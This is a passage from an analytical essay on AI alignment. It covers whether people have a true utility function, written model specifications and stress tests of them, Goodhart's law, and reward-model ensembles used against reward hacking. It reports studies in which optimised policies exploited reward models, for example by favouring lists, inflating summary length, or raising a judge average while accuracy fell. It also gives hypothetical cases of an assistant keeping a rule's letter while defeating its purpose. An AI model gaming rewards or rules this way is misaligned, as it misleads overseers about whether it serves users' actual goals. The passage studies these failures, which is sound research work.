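A utility function over whole histories can encode any such standard by giving 1 to histories without a forbidden act and 0 to all others. But this function would rate plan B and a properly authorised plan A as equally good, whereas the standard only permits both without ranking them.

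### Written standards in use

Developers already judge their systems partly by norms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they often ask raters how well a response follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than which response they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the answers are evidence about norms such as harmlessness, even though developers call them preferences.

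OpenAI also publishes a written standard for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025). It begins with the company's goals, which include making useful models and preventing serious harm, and acknowledges that these goals can conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the goals help interpret the rules but are not instructions to the model. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, in which every rule and instruction has a level of authority and higher levels override lower ones.

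Some of the rules are hard limits that neither users nor developers can override, such as the rule against helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults, such as the rule against abuse, which a user can override by asking the model to mock them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi describes the document as a five-level "deontological" chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. Deontological rules judge acts by whether they are allowed, not by their results.

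Anthropic uses a written constitution for a similar purpose. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. The principles therefore shape the training signal, and people can also compare the finished model with them.

OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and that publishing the spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

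### Testing the rules with conflicting values

A standard of this kind works only if it permits at least one act and people can tell which acts it permits. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where these conditions fail. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had three AI models write user requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favours one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

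Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which Zhang and colleagues used to score the actual answers. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. They treated 1.5 as high, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 3 and half score 6. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

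They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole document and voted on each answer, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
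| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail, Zhang and colleagues think the Spec is probably at fault, especially if the five answers differ widely. In the terms used above, the rules may conflict so badly that N(h) is empty. One of their examples is a request for information that could help either a researcher or someone planning harm. Refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions, while answering may break a safety rule. The chain of command doesn't help much, because the Spec doesn't list the risk, so it's unclear whether the safety rule applies.

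But five models from one company may also all fail because they share a flaw. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The Spec tells models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion, so they may all have missed a compliant answer. The share of scenarios in which all five fail is therefore only a rough estimate of how often the rules make compliance impossible.

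Gaps in the Spec are a different problem. When a user in danger asked how to build a firearm from household items, every model refused. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all the answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the Spec. A defender of the definition could fairly reply that a standard of permitted acts isn't meant to pick out the best one, but this means that a system can be fully compliant and still much less helpful than it could be.

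The judges also disagreed about what the rules mean. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge found nothing false in the model's curriculum, while another said that deliberately omitting established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. These disagreements greatly affect the results. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

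### Whether a fixed text can settle conflicts

More careful drafting could remove some of these conflicts, but Spizzirri argues that it can't remove them all, because a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights for drafters to find. A content moderation system, for example, has to balance free expression against users' safety. It can represent the two values separately, but when it acts it must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that a hidden weighting assumes a common measure after all, that an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to be aligned, and that asking about every decision is impractical. He thinks meta-preferences don't help either, because they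 can also conflict.

He adds that an AI system can change the world in ways that make its rules obsolete. Suppose a developer requires an assistant to get users' consent and defines consent as explicit approval. The assistant then becomes close to its users and learns that trusting users approve more readily. It still gets explicit approval, but that approval is weaker evidence of consent than it was when the developer wrote the rule.

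Spizzirri criticizes closed specifications, which have stopped changing in response to what they govern. He accepts that they are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. He doesn't think regular revision is enough for more autonomous systems, because each new version is also fixed until the next. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts they use to interpret them, develop through continuing interaction with people.

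Defenders of written standards reply that a system that chooses arbitrarily loses its claim to be aligned only if alignment means choosing the best option. A system that tosses a coin between two incomparable acts breaks no norm if the standard permits both. These defenders add that a standard can specify who decides, as the rule about Ana's engagements does. The assistant then has to ask Ana only about the choices its role reserves for her, which is more practical than asking about everything.

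They can also defend revision. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to clarify it. Spizzirri would answer that the system still interprets the text with concepts fixed in training. But he admits that his alternative has risks, including that the system's values could drift away from human ones or that someone could manipulate them. His alternative would also make misalignment harder to define, because the standard would change along with the system.

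Spizzirri gives good reasons to doubt that a fixed text can identify the right act in every conflict. His argument is much weaker against using a text only to identify clearly forbidden acts.

### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, agree that written principles are too vague, but think more structure would help. In their example, a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, but refusing would help the student learn. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the model has to guess, and may guess differently next time. Written principles can also include things that aren't values, such as political slogans.

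They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A thick model might require that a value be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It might also require evidence that a community really follows a norm, or a reason why one value improves on another. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as parts of respect, which explains when each should take priority.

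Moral graph elicitation, an existing method, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions are about what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive, because asking for preferences or principles might produce only "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

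A thick model could help Ana's assistant apply its rule to new cases. If the model records that she wants to be asked because her friends rely on her, the assistant has a reason to ask before moving a dinner, not just before cancelling one. But somebody must decide which restrictions to impose, and a restriction meant to exclude slogans could also exclude sincere political commitments. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

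### Who sets the norms

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens have written parts of it. The company also collects public feedback, but a group of its own staff approves the final text. This process falls well short of an agreement among everyone the models affect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have three answers to the worry that people won't agree. Developers can use norms that people would accept if they negotiated. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own system under its own norms. Where a system greatly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards to avoid the worst results.

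The last two answers are plausible for many products. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because predicting what people would accept requires a model of what they value, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that we can't infer one from behaviour alone. Still, predicting whether people would accept a particular norm is easier than finding their complete utility function.

People can also agree on bad norms. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, their standard will permit it, and a system that discriminates in that way will meet the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore require norms that developers can justify to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This gives people a way to criticise a standard, but they will disagree about what is reasonable.

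### Keeping the letter of a rule

A system can also comply with a good norm while defeating its purpose. Edelman and colleagues warn of trading bots that obey the letter of financial regulations while exploiting the spirit of the market's rules. Similarly, if Ana's assistant is only required to ask her first, it could comply by sending her a question at three in the morning, waiting one minute and then cancelling the dinner.

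This looks like proxy failure again: the rule's wording is the proxy, and its purpose is the missing standard. People who ask before cancelling usually wait for an answer, so in ordinary cases following the wording also serves the purpose. An assistant that treats the rule as an obstacle will search for permitted acts that raise its score, and may find some that the rule's author never considered. Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart's law already covers rules of this form, since their regulator permits only states where a metric reaches some threshold.

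But the purpose of a rule is a less demanding standard than a true utility function. To apply it, we only have to settle whether Ana had a real chance to decide about the dinner, without ranking her evenings. She did not have that chance at three in the morning.

A rule can have more than one purpose. This rule might exist to give Ana control over her commitments or to let her friends rely on her. The question at three in the morning defeats both purposes. If she told the assistant in advance to cancel anything it chose, she would keep control but her friends could no longer rely on her. People who agree on the rule could then disagree about whether the assistant had gone wrong, much as the three readings differ on plan B.

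In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, which rules out the worst evasions but makes compliance harder to judge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. One AI judge defended the refusal by citing the Spec's section on letter and spirit, which lets a model push back against requests that go against the user's interests. Another judge called the refusal a violation because the Spec allows users to transform their own material. A standard limited to its letter might have avoided this dispute, but it would also permit evasions such as cancelling Ana's dinner while she was asleep.

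## Whether a missing utility function differs from an unknown one

A rule can forbid plan C, but Ana's assistant still has to choose among the remaining plans, and the three readings rank those differently. One reading may be correct, in which case V exists but the assistant doesn't know it. Marklund and colleagues assume this when they put a probability distribution over reward functions. Or there may be no fact that makes any reading correct, in which case V is missing.

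When V is unknown, the standard approach in decision theory is to give each candidate a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. If V is missing, there is no true candidate for the probabilities to be about, and the approach loses its usual justification. An assistant could still weight the candidates, but the weights would express how much each one should count, and evidence about which one is true couldn't correct them.

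### Ten models of a meal

Steiner gives an example in which an average seems to be a bad guide. Ten models estimate how much someone will like a meal, on a scale meant to run up to 10. Nine of them score it 2, and the tenth scores it 1,000. The average is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

so a system that maximises the average would serve this meal in preference to one that all ten models score 10. Steiner would avoid it. He wants a rule that gives more weight to the pessimistic models or penalises disagreement, which would keep the system within the domain of validity of the person's preferences. He argues that such caution would make no sense if one of the models were true, because the right response would then be to update the probabilities on the evidence and take the weighted average.

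### Three rules for Ana's assistant

The assistant could choose the plan with the highest mean score across the readings, choose the plan whose lowest score is highest (the worst-case rule), or only rule out dominated plans. The table shows the results of these rules for the original scores and for scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each reading, like the flatmates' utilities.

| Option | Mean | Lowest score | Mean, rescaled | Lowest score, rescaled | Dominated by |
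|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.17 | Plan A |
| Plan A | 6.33 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.21 | None |
| Plan B | 6 | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | None |
| Plan C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Every other option |
| Plan D | 11 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.29 | None |

The mean selects plan D on the original scores and plan A after rescaling, as the flatmates' average utility did. The worst-case rule selects A on the original scores and D after rescaling, so it also needs a common scale. Dominance doesn't need one, and it leaves A, B and D as options on either scale.

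On the original scale, plan D has a higher mean than plan A even when the reading based on what Ana endorses gets little weight. If the assistant gives that reading a weight of only 12 per cent and splits the rest equally between the other two, the mean is 6.52 for plan D and 6.44 for plan A, although the other two readings both rank D below doing nothing.

The worst-case rule requires more of the scale than the mean does. Adding 10 to every score in one column leaves the order of the means unchanged, but it can change which reading supplies a plan's lowest score. Reward models for language models have this problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Each reward model can add its own constant to all of those scores, which makes the minimum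 or median across several models meaningless. They removed this freedom with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. The penalty makes the calculation possible, but it is a convention and doesn't show that a point means the same thing in every model.

### How someone who believes in V can be cautious

A defender of V can also refuse Steiner's meal. One reason is regressional Goodhart. The option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. In one of its examples, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment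 is also 0.85.

The Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the value one would have expected for that kind of option before seeing the estimate. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options looked alike beforehand, this lowers the expected gain without changing which option ranks first. The choice changes only when some estimates are noisier than others, and disagreement between models can be a sign of noise.

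For the meal, suppose that true values are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the ten scores are independent, noisy measurements of this meal's value. Their spread gives the average of 101.8 a standard error of about 100. Treating that as the size of a normal error, Bayes' rule gives the average a weight of 2² / (2² + 100²), or about 0.0004, and the estimate becomes

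5 + 0.0004 × (101.8 − 5) ≈ 5.04.

A meal that all ten models score 6 would have an estimate of 6 and be chosen. This reasoning avoids the strange meal, but it depends on the assumption that the strange meal has a true value.

The result is different if the models are rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If they are equally likely, the expected value is 101.8. To prefer the meal that scores 6 in every model, the decision-maker must give the tenth model a probability below 0.4 per cent. That may be reasonable, since the scale only goes up to ten. But if the tenth model's score were a million, the probability would have to be below about four in a million. This limit falls roughly in proportion as the outlying score rises, whereas Steiner's caution doesn't depend on how large that score is.

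Some defenders of V would not assign probabilities. *Breaking the Optimizer's Curse* recommends taking the most pessimistic view of utility across hypotheses under Knightian uncertainty, which is too deep for definite probabilities. This worst-case rule can be used even if one hypothesis is true, so Steiner is wrong that caution makes no sense if there is one true model, though he is right that a simple weighted average doesn't provide it.

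### How far Bayesian caution can be trusted

*AISC team report*, on Goodhart's law, concludes that maximising expected utility is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, claims held with 70 per cent confidence turn out true 70 per cent of the time. The report adds that a mistake in the agent's initial probabilities can greatly affect the true utility it achieves. *Goodhart's Curse* suggests that such mistakes will matter, because a search over a very wide range of options tends to find whatever flaws the probabilities contain. Even without flaws, *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a Bayesian estimate, which can remove predictable disappointment, is very often too hard to compute in the cases of interest.

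*Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* points out that a weighted mixture of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. Averaging gives a system only a weak incentive to serve several candidate functions at once. In an example from the discussion of that essay, a system gives equal probability to a utility function that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. It has enough material for 100 paperclips, 90 staples or 40 objects that work as both. The expected values are 50, 45 and 40, so it makes only paperclips. If the true function counts staples, the system has achieved nothing, even though it gave that function a probability of one-half.

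Armstrong replied that this happens only if utility is roughly proportional to resources. If each function instead falls steeply as its object disappears, splitting the material can be better. If utility is the square root of the number of objects, making 50 paperclips and 45 staples has an expected value of about 6.9, while making only paperclips has an expected value of 5. The reply is correct, but the system would need to know how utility falls as each object becomes scarce, which is a substantial part of what it was uncertain about.

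Strong guarantees for Bayesian methods usually require realizability, the assumption that at least one candidate is correct. *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* points out that without a true utility function, it is unclear how to ask how well the system is doing. Armstrong responded by defining the desired utility function as the output of a constructive process. Once the process and its normative assumptions are fixed, its output is a definite fact that a system can assign probabilities to. This turns a missing utility function into an unknown one, but only by choosing a process, and someone who doubts that a true utility function exists will ask why that process is the right one.

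### Decisions that separate the two views

The two views agree about dominated plans. If every reading has a positive weight, plan C can't have the highest weighted average, so neither view recommends it. Both views can also support caution about plan D, so choosing plan A doesn't reveal whether someone believes in V.

They differ more clearly about what to pay for information. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives the standard formula for the value of learning an unknown parameter θ that affects the value f of each option x:

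E[maxₓ f_θ(x)] − maxₓ E[f_θ(x)].

This is the average result of choosing after learning θ, minus the average result of choosing the option that looks best beforehand. Suppose one reading of Ana is true, each is equally likely, and they share a scale. If the assistant learned which reading was true, it would choose B, A or D, for an average of (9 + 6 + 25) / 3 = 13.33. Without learning it, its best choice is D, which averages 11. The assistant should therefore give up at most 2.33 points of Ana's evening to find out. If no reading is true, that information doesn't exist and the assistant should give up nothing for it.

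Someone who doubts that V exists can still have reasons to ask Ana questions. On either view, it's worth knowing whether she wants the assistant to disregard her habits, because that bears on how to treat the reading based on them. And someone who believes in V shouldn't gather evidence that can't distinguish the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that watching Ana for longer can't separate her goals from their exact opposite without further assumptions. The two views differ over evidence that would settle the matter only if V exists. If Ana could spend a month thinking about her evenings, a believer in V might treat her conclusion as the answer. Steiner would treat it as one more reading, which might deserve a lot of weight because Ana wants it to.

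The views also differ about how long caution should last. If the assistant avoids plan D only because it doesn't know whether the third reading is true, it should choose D once it becomes confident that the reading is true. If no reading is true, the assistant can't discover that the third one is, and D could become acceptable only if Ana's preferences, including her meta-preferences, changed.

### The 2023 experiments with reward-model ensembles

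Both views give a reason to watch for disagreement between models. Researchers have used ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same answers, to study whether disagreement reveals failure in practice.

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, learned from those labels. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

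They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, and then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. With clean labels, all three rules improved the final true reward by up to about 30 per cent over single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 per cent, but as selection became stronger, the true reward eventually fell when they used the mean, though not when they used either of the other two rules.

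Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the damage, but preventing over-optimisation also required a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using preference data from human raters. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, combining five random seeds for pretraining (the initial training on general text) with five for fine-tuning on the task. The models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But on the two tasks with human preference data, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

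This suggested that ensembles with varied pretraining would work better, and they did. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summaries against the starting model's. Summaries selected by averaging five reward models with different pretraining won 90 per cent of the comparisons. The win rate was 87.3 per cent for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3 per cent on average for a single model.

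However, the ensemble members also made the same mistakes, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the errors. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and raters hadn't favoured them, yet after reinforcement learning against the ensemble about half were. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation had moved the answers far from the training data, to a region where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

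### Errors that every judge shares

Later work has confirmed this limit with more varied models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the average verdict of four evaluators, which were the model itself and three others from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept rising while accuracy fell.

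Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why scores alone can't expose a shared error. They write each judge's score for an answer as its true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. If we raise the supposed quality of some answers and lower that of others, so that the changes average to zero, and subtract the same changes from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, three judges who all score an answer 8 may be right, or the answer may be worth 3 and all three may overrate it by 5. Their agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases. Choosing between these explanations requires an outside standard or a further assumption about the judges.

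Shared errors also limit what extra judges can add. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 in this formula.

More cautious ways of combining scores didn't help much either. In another test, five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, and choosing by the minimum score gave 13, while the best single judge got 9. The language model was weak, and only 44 problems had a correct candidate, so the test can't establish which rule is best. It does show that using the minimum makes little difference when the judges share errors.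 The theory in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging more, but its guarantee depends on how close the proxy is to a "gold" reward.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when several value estimates, or several simulated human raters, disagree about it. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with other methods, in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that a true reward exists and that the proxy is close to it wherever disagreement is small. The list-shaped answers are a counterexample to this if they were as bad as Eisenstein and colleagues thought.

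### Training against the worst case

Another approach starts with a set of possible rewards instead of a few trained models. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and they train a policy to do as well as possible on the least favourable one. They give all these functions the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy to put them on a common scale.

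Let P be the policy's proxy return above that of the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² have the same meaning as in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee. For any reward function in the set, the improvement over the reference policy is at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

again in standard deviations, provided the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. If P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guarantee is a gain of at least 0.46 when r is 0.9. When r is 0.4, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.52. The same policy can therefore be safe or risky depending on r, which designers usually don't know. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return.

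They compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' in five environments, including traffic and pandemic simulations and a language-model task. Their method achieved better worst-case returns and competitive true returns. In the language-model task, an ensemble improved the true return only slightly and had a lower worst-case return than their method. The worst-case results are partly to be expected, since their method optimises that measure and the others don't.

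Their theorem assumes that the true reward is in the set, but the formula holds for every member. Someone who doubts V can therefore use the formula as a guarantee for all the readings in the set. The three readings of Ana don't all fit into such a set, because the method assumes that the proxy correlates positively with the reward, and the proxy's correlation with what she does was negative under the earlier assistant. The earlier assistant also never carried out plans C or D, so the set includes rewards under which those plans score arbitrarily badly. The method would avoid both plans, without distinguishing a plan that is bad on every reading from one that Ana would endorse on reflection.

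### Detecting failure and defining it

Nearly all these experiments include a true reward: a large reward model for Coste and colleagues, the correct answer for the mathematics tests, and a reward withheld from training for Liu and colleagues. Researchers can then check whether models disagree where the true reward is low, which tests whether disagreement is a warning sign of failure. This check can't test the proposal that disagreement between reasonable readings is part of what failure means, because the true reward already defines which results are failures.

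The experiments are also closer to the case of an unknown V because Coste and colleagues' five reward models learned from the same labels and differed through chance differences in training. Their disagreements were therefore mostly errors about a single target. The readings of Ana differ because they are based on different evidence about her, and more training data of one kind wouldn't make them agree.

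The shared errors don't refute Steiner. The ensemble members agreed that lists were good, but the researchers judged that the answers had become formulaic and called the result reward hacking. Relative Goodhart counts that judgment as a reasonable model too, so the reasonable models disagreed. Agreement among five similar reward models is therefore weak evidence that all reasonable models agree, and a designer can't apply Steiner's test just by training more copies of a reward model.

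A comparison by Afrin and Shihab comes closer to the case of a missing V. They held two reward models from different families out of the ensemble and used each as an outside standard of quality. The two standards' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems, which have correct answers, but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The ensemble's apparent loss of quality therefore depended on which standard they used. One or both standards may have measured quality badly on the open-ended prompts, or there may have been no single ranking to measure.

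## Whether proxy failure can be described without a goal that was missed

If there is no single ranking of answers to measure, it is unclear what it means for the answers to get worse. A reader raised a general version of this problem with Steiner. The reader argued that if there is no fact about what a person wants overall, there is no fact about whether an AI system is aligned with that person, and so there is no alignment problem.

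### No fact, no misalignment

Written out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. An AI system is aligned with a person if and only if it pursues what that person wants overall.
2. If there is no fact about what the person wants overall, there is no fact about whether a system pursues it.
3. Some AI systems would definitely be misaligned with people.
4. Therefore there is a fact about what people want overall.

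Steiner accepts step 3, since he wrote his posts to explain how AI systems go wrong. He has to reject step 1 or step 2 to avoid the conclusion.

The reader added that there seems to be such a fact, even if it is hard to predict. Steiner wasn't persuaded, and gave his own driving as an example. His behavior fits two interpretations. In one, he wants above all to survive, and he drives only because his culture treats it as normal and he has a poor feel for statistics. In the other, driving is reasonable and his goal is more complicated than survival.

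The reader replied that evidence about evolution and the brain could help to choose between interpretations, and that a limit on inferring values doesn't show that values don't exist. Steiner answered that evolution is informative only to someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and so has already interpreted some of them. This is a good answer to the first point, but the second still stands, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about what an observer can infer and would hold even if every person had a V.

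On the argument itself, Steiner referred the reader to his posts on relative Goodhart. There he rejects step 1 by defining bad behaviour through comparisons between readings of a person and through the person's meta-preferences, without mentioning what the person wants overall.

### Settled and unsettled comparisons

Another answer rejects step 2. The measured length of a coastline depends on the ruler's length, and no ruler is the correct one, but Norway's coast is longer than Belgium's by any sensible ruler. Similarly, there may be no fact about how Ana ranks all her possible evenings, but it can still be a fact that she is worse off with plan C than with an ordinary evening.

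Suppose a comparison is settled when one option dominates the other on Ana's three readings. Her five options form ten pairs. Five of these are settled, including plan C against the baseline, and the other five are not.

Some choices can then be definitely aligned or definitely misaligned while others are unsettled. If an aligned assistant must choose the best plan, no choice is definitely aligned, because the best plan is B, A or D depending on the reading. But choosing C or doing nothing is definitely misaligned, since neither is best on any reading. If an aligned assistant only has to avoid leaving Ana worse off than the baseline, plan A is definitely aligned, plan C is definitely misaligned, and B and D are unsettled. On either definition, step 3 is true even though no complete ranking exists.

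A reader could object that this works only if something rules out the reading that reverses all of Ana's goals. If a fact about Ana rules it out, there is at least a partial fact about what she wants. If a convention does, the verdict on plan C depends on that convention. The middle answer therefore shows that misalignment doesn't require a complete fact about what people want, but it doesn't show that misalignment requires no such facts.

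### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes proxy failure in four terms meant to cover institutions, brains and evolution as well as AI.

- A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to agents.
- The goal is the state that the regulator seeks to establish.
- An agent is whatever the regulator rewards or selects, such as a person, an animal or a pattern of activity in the brain.
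- A proxy is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal.

John and colleagues give three reasons why regulators need proxies. A regulator often can't observe its goal directly, it can't predict every consequence of what agents do, and it has to choose between options. To pick the better of any two options consistently, it needs to rank them all, which implies giving each a single number. John and colleagues accept that not every goal can be expressed this way. A proxy may therefore rank two options that the goal leaves unranked, in which case its ranking is arbitrary but not mistaken.

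They argue that pressure towards failure arises when feedback depends on the proxy and the system is complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. Agents then tend to find those actions, which often require fewer resources. This pressure doesn't guarantee failure, because other forces may limit it. For example, a company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt.

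Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared bubonic plague paid rat catchers for each dead rat, and later paid anyone one cent per tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails. Some residents also bred rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless rats and the rat population surged. The regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number of tails. Killing a rat served both the goal and the proxy, while cutting off its tail and letting it go served only the proxy.

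The scheme failed by the officials' goal, though it worked well for the breeders, who wanted income, until it ended. John and colleagues say that a claim of failure is specific to the regulator's goal, not the agent's. This makes their vocabulary asymmetric, unlike hackability, but the asymmetry comes from deciding who counts as the regulator.

Two commentaries published with John and colleagues' article question this reading of Hanoi. The psychologist Bruce Burns suggests that tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if residents had cared as much as the officials about reducing rat numbers. He concludes that the remedy may be to align the two parties' goals instead of improving the proxy. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thinks the goal was at fault. The officials wanted to build an ideal France in Asia, and its sewers made a perfect home for rats in a tropical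 climate. He argues that abstract goals such as justice or safety have no single correct translation into a measure, so people shouldn't classify proxies for them as successes or failures.

That conclusion is too strong. A safety score that rises while more people die has failed by any sensible account of safety, even though nobody can say exactly what safety is. His argument works better for mild cases, where the proxy does well by one account of the goal but not by another.

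### When nobody holds the goal

The officials in Hanoi could have stated their goal, but in sexual selection nobody states one. Peahens choose mates partly by their tails, so in John and colleagues' terms the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, the tail is the proxy and the goal is fit offspring. A peahen may have no idea of this goal. John and colleagues justify attributing it to her by appealing to teleonomy, the practice of describing a system as if it had a goal because the description explains its behaviour efficiently.

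Whether a proxy has failed can depend on which goal is chosen. The biologist Ronald Fisher argued that a peahen who preferred small tails would have sons whom other peahens found unattractive. Large tails could therefore persist even if they indicated nothing about health. Suppose that a short-tailed son has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to breed and would then father 2 chicks, while a long-tailed son has a 40 per cent chance and would father 4. Choosing a long-tailed mate is a failure if the peahen's goal is sons who survive, but a success if her goal is grandchildren, because a long-tailed son fathers 1.6 chicks on average and a short-tailed son 1.2. One commentary denies that runaway selection of this kind is a proxy failure.

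Jonathan Bartlett, another commentator on John and colleagues, objects that they give no objective method for identifying a system's goals, so an investigator may assign whatever goal suits the argument. He recommends a criterion from Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, under which a process is directed at a goal if reaching the goal uses the system's energy and helps to maintain the system's organisation. This would count feeding as goal-directed and exclude many invented purposes. It is less helpful for the peahen, because having offspring maintains her lineage rather than her body, and someone must decide whether the system is the lineage or the body.

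John and colleagues already accept part of this objection. They write that calling something a proxy failure requires attributing a specific goal to the system, and that proxies are the only tangible traces goals leave in the physical world. Their example of artificial sweeteners shows that whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal is attributed. Sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value, and aspartame triggers the taste receptor without supplying much energy. This is a failure relative to the receptor's evolutionary function, but a success relative to the goals of someone who wants a sweet drink with few calories.

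Goals can also change while a proxy stays in use. In a commentary on John and colleagues, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how animal welfare scientists came to rely on signs of stress, such as hormone levels in the blood. These were reasonable measures when the dominant definition of welfare was how well an animal copes with its situation. As more scientists came to define welfare by what animals feel, the measures looked inadequate because they leave out positive experiences.

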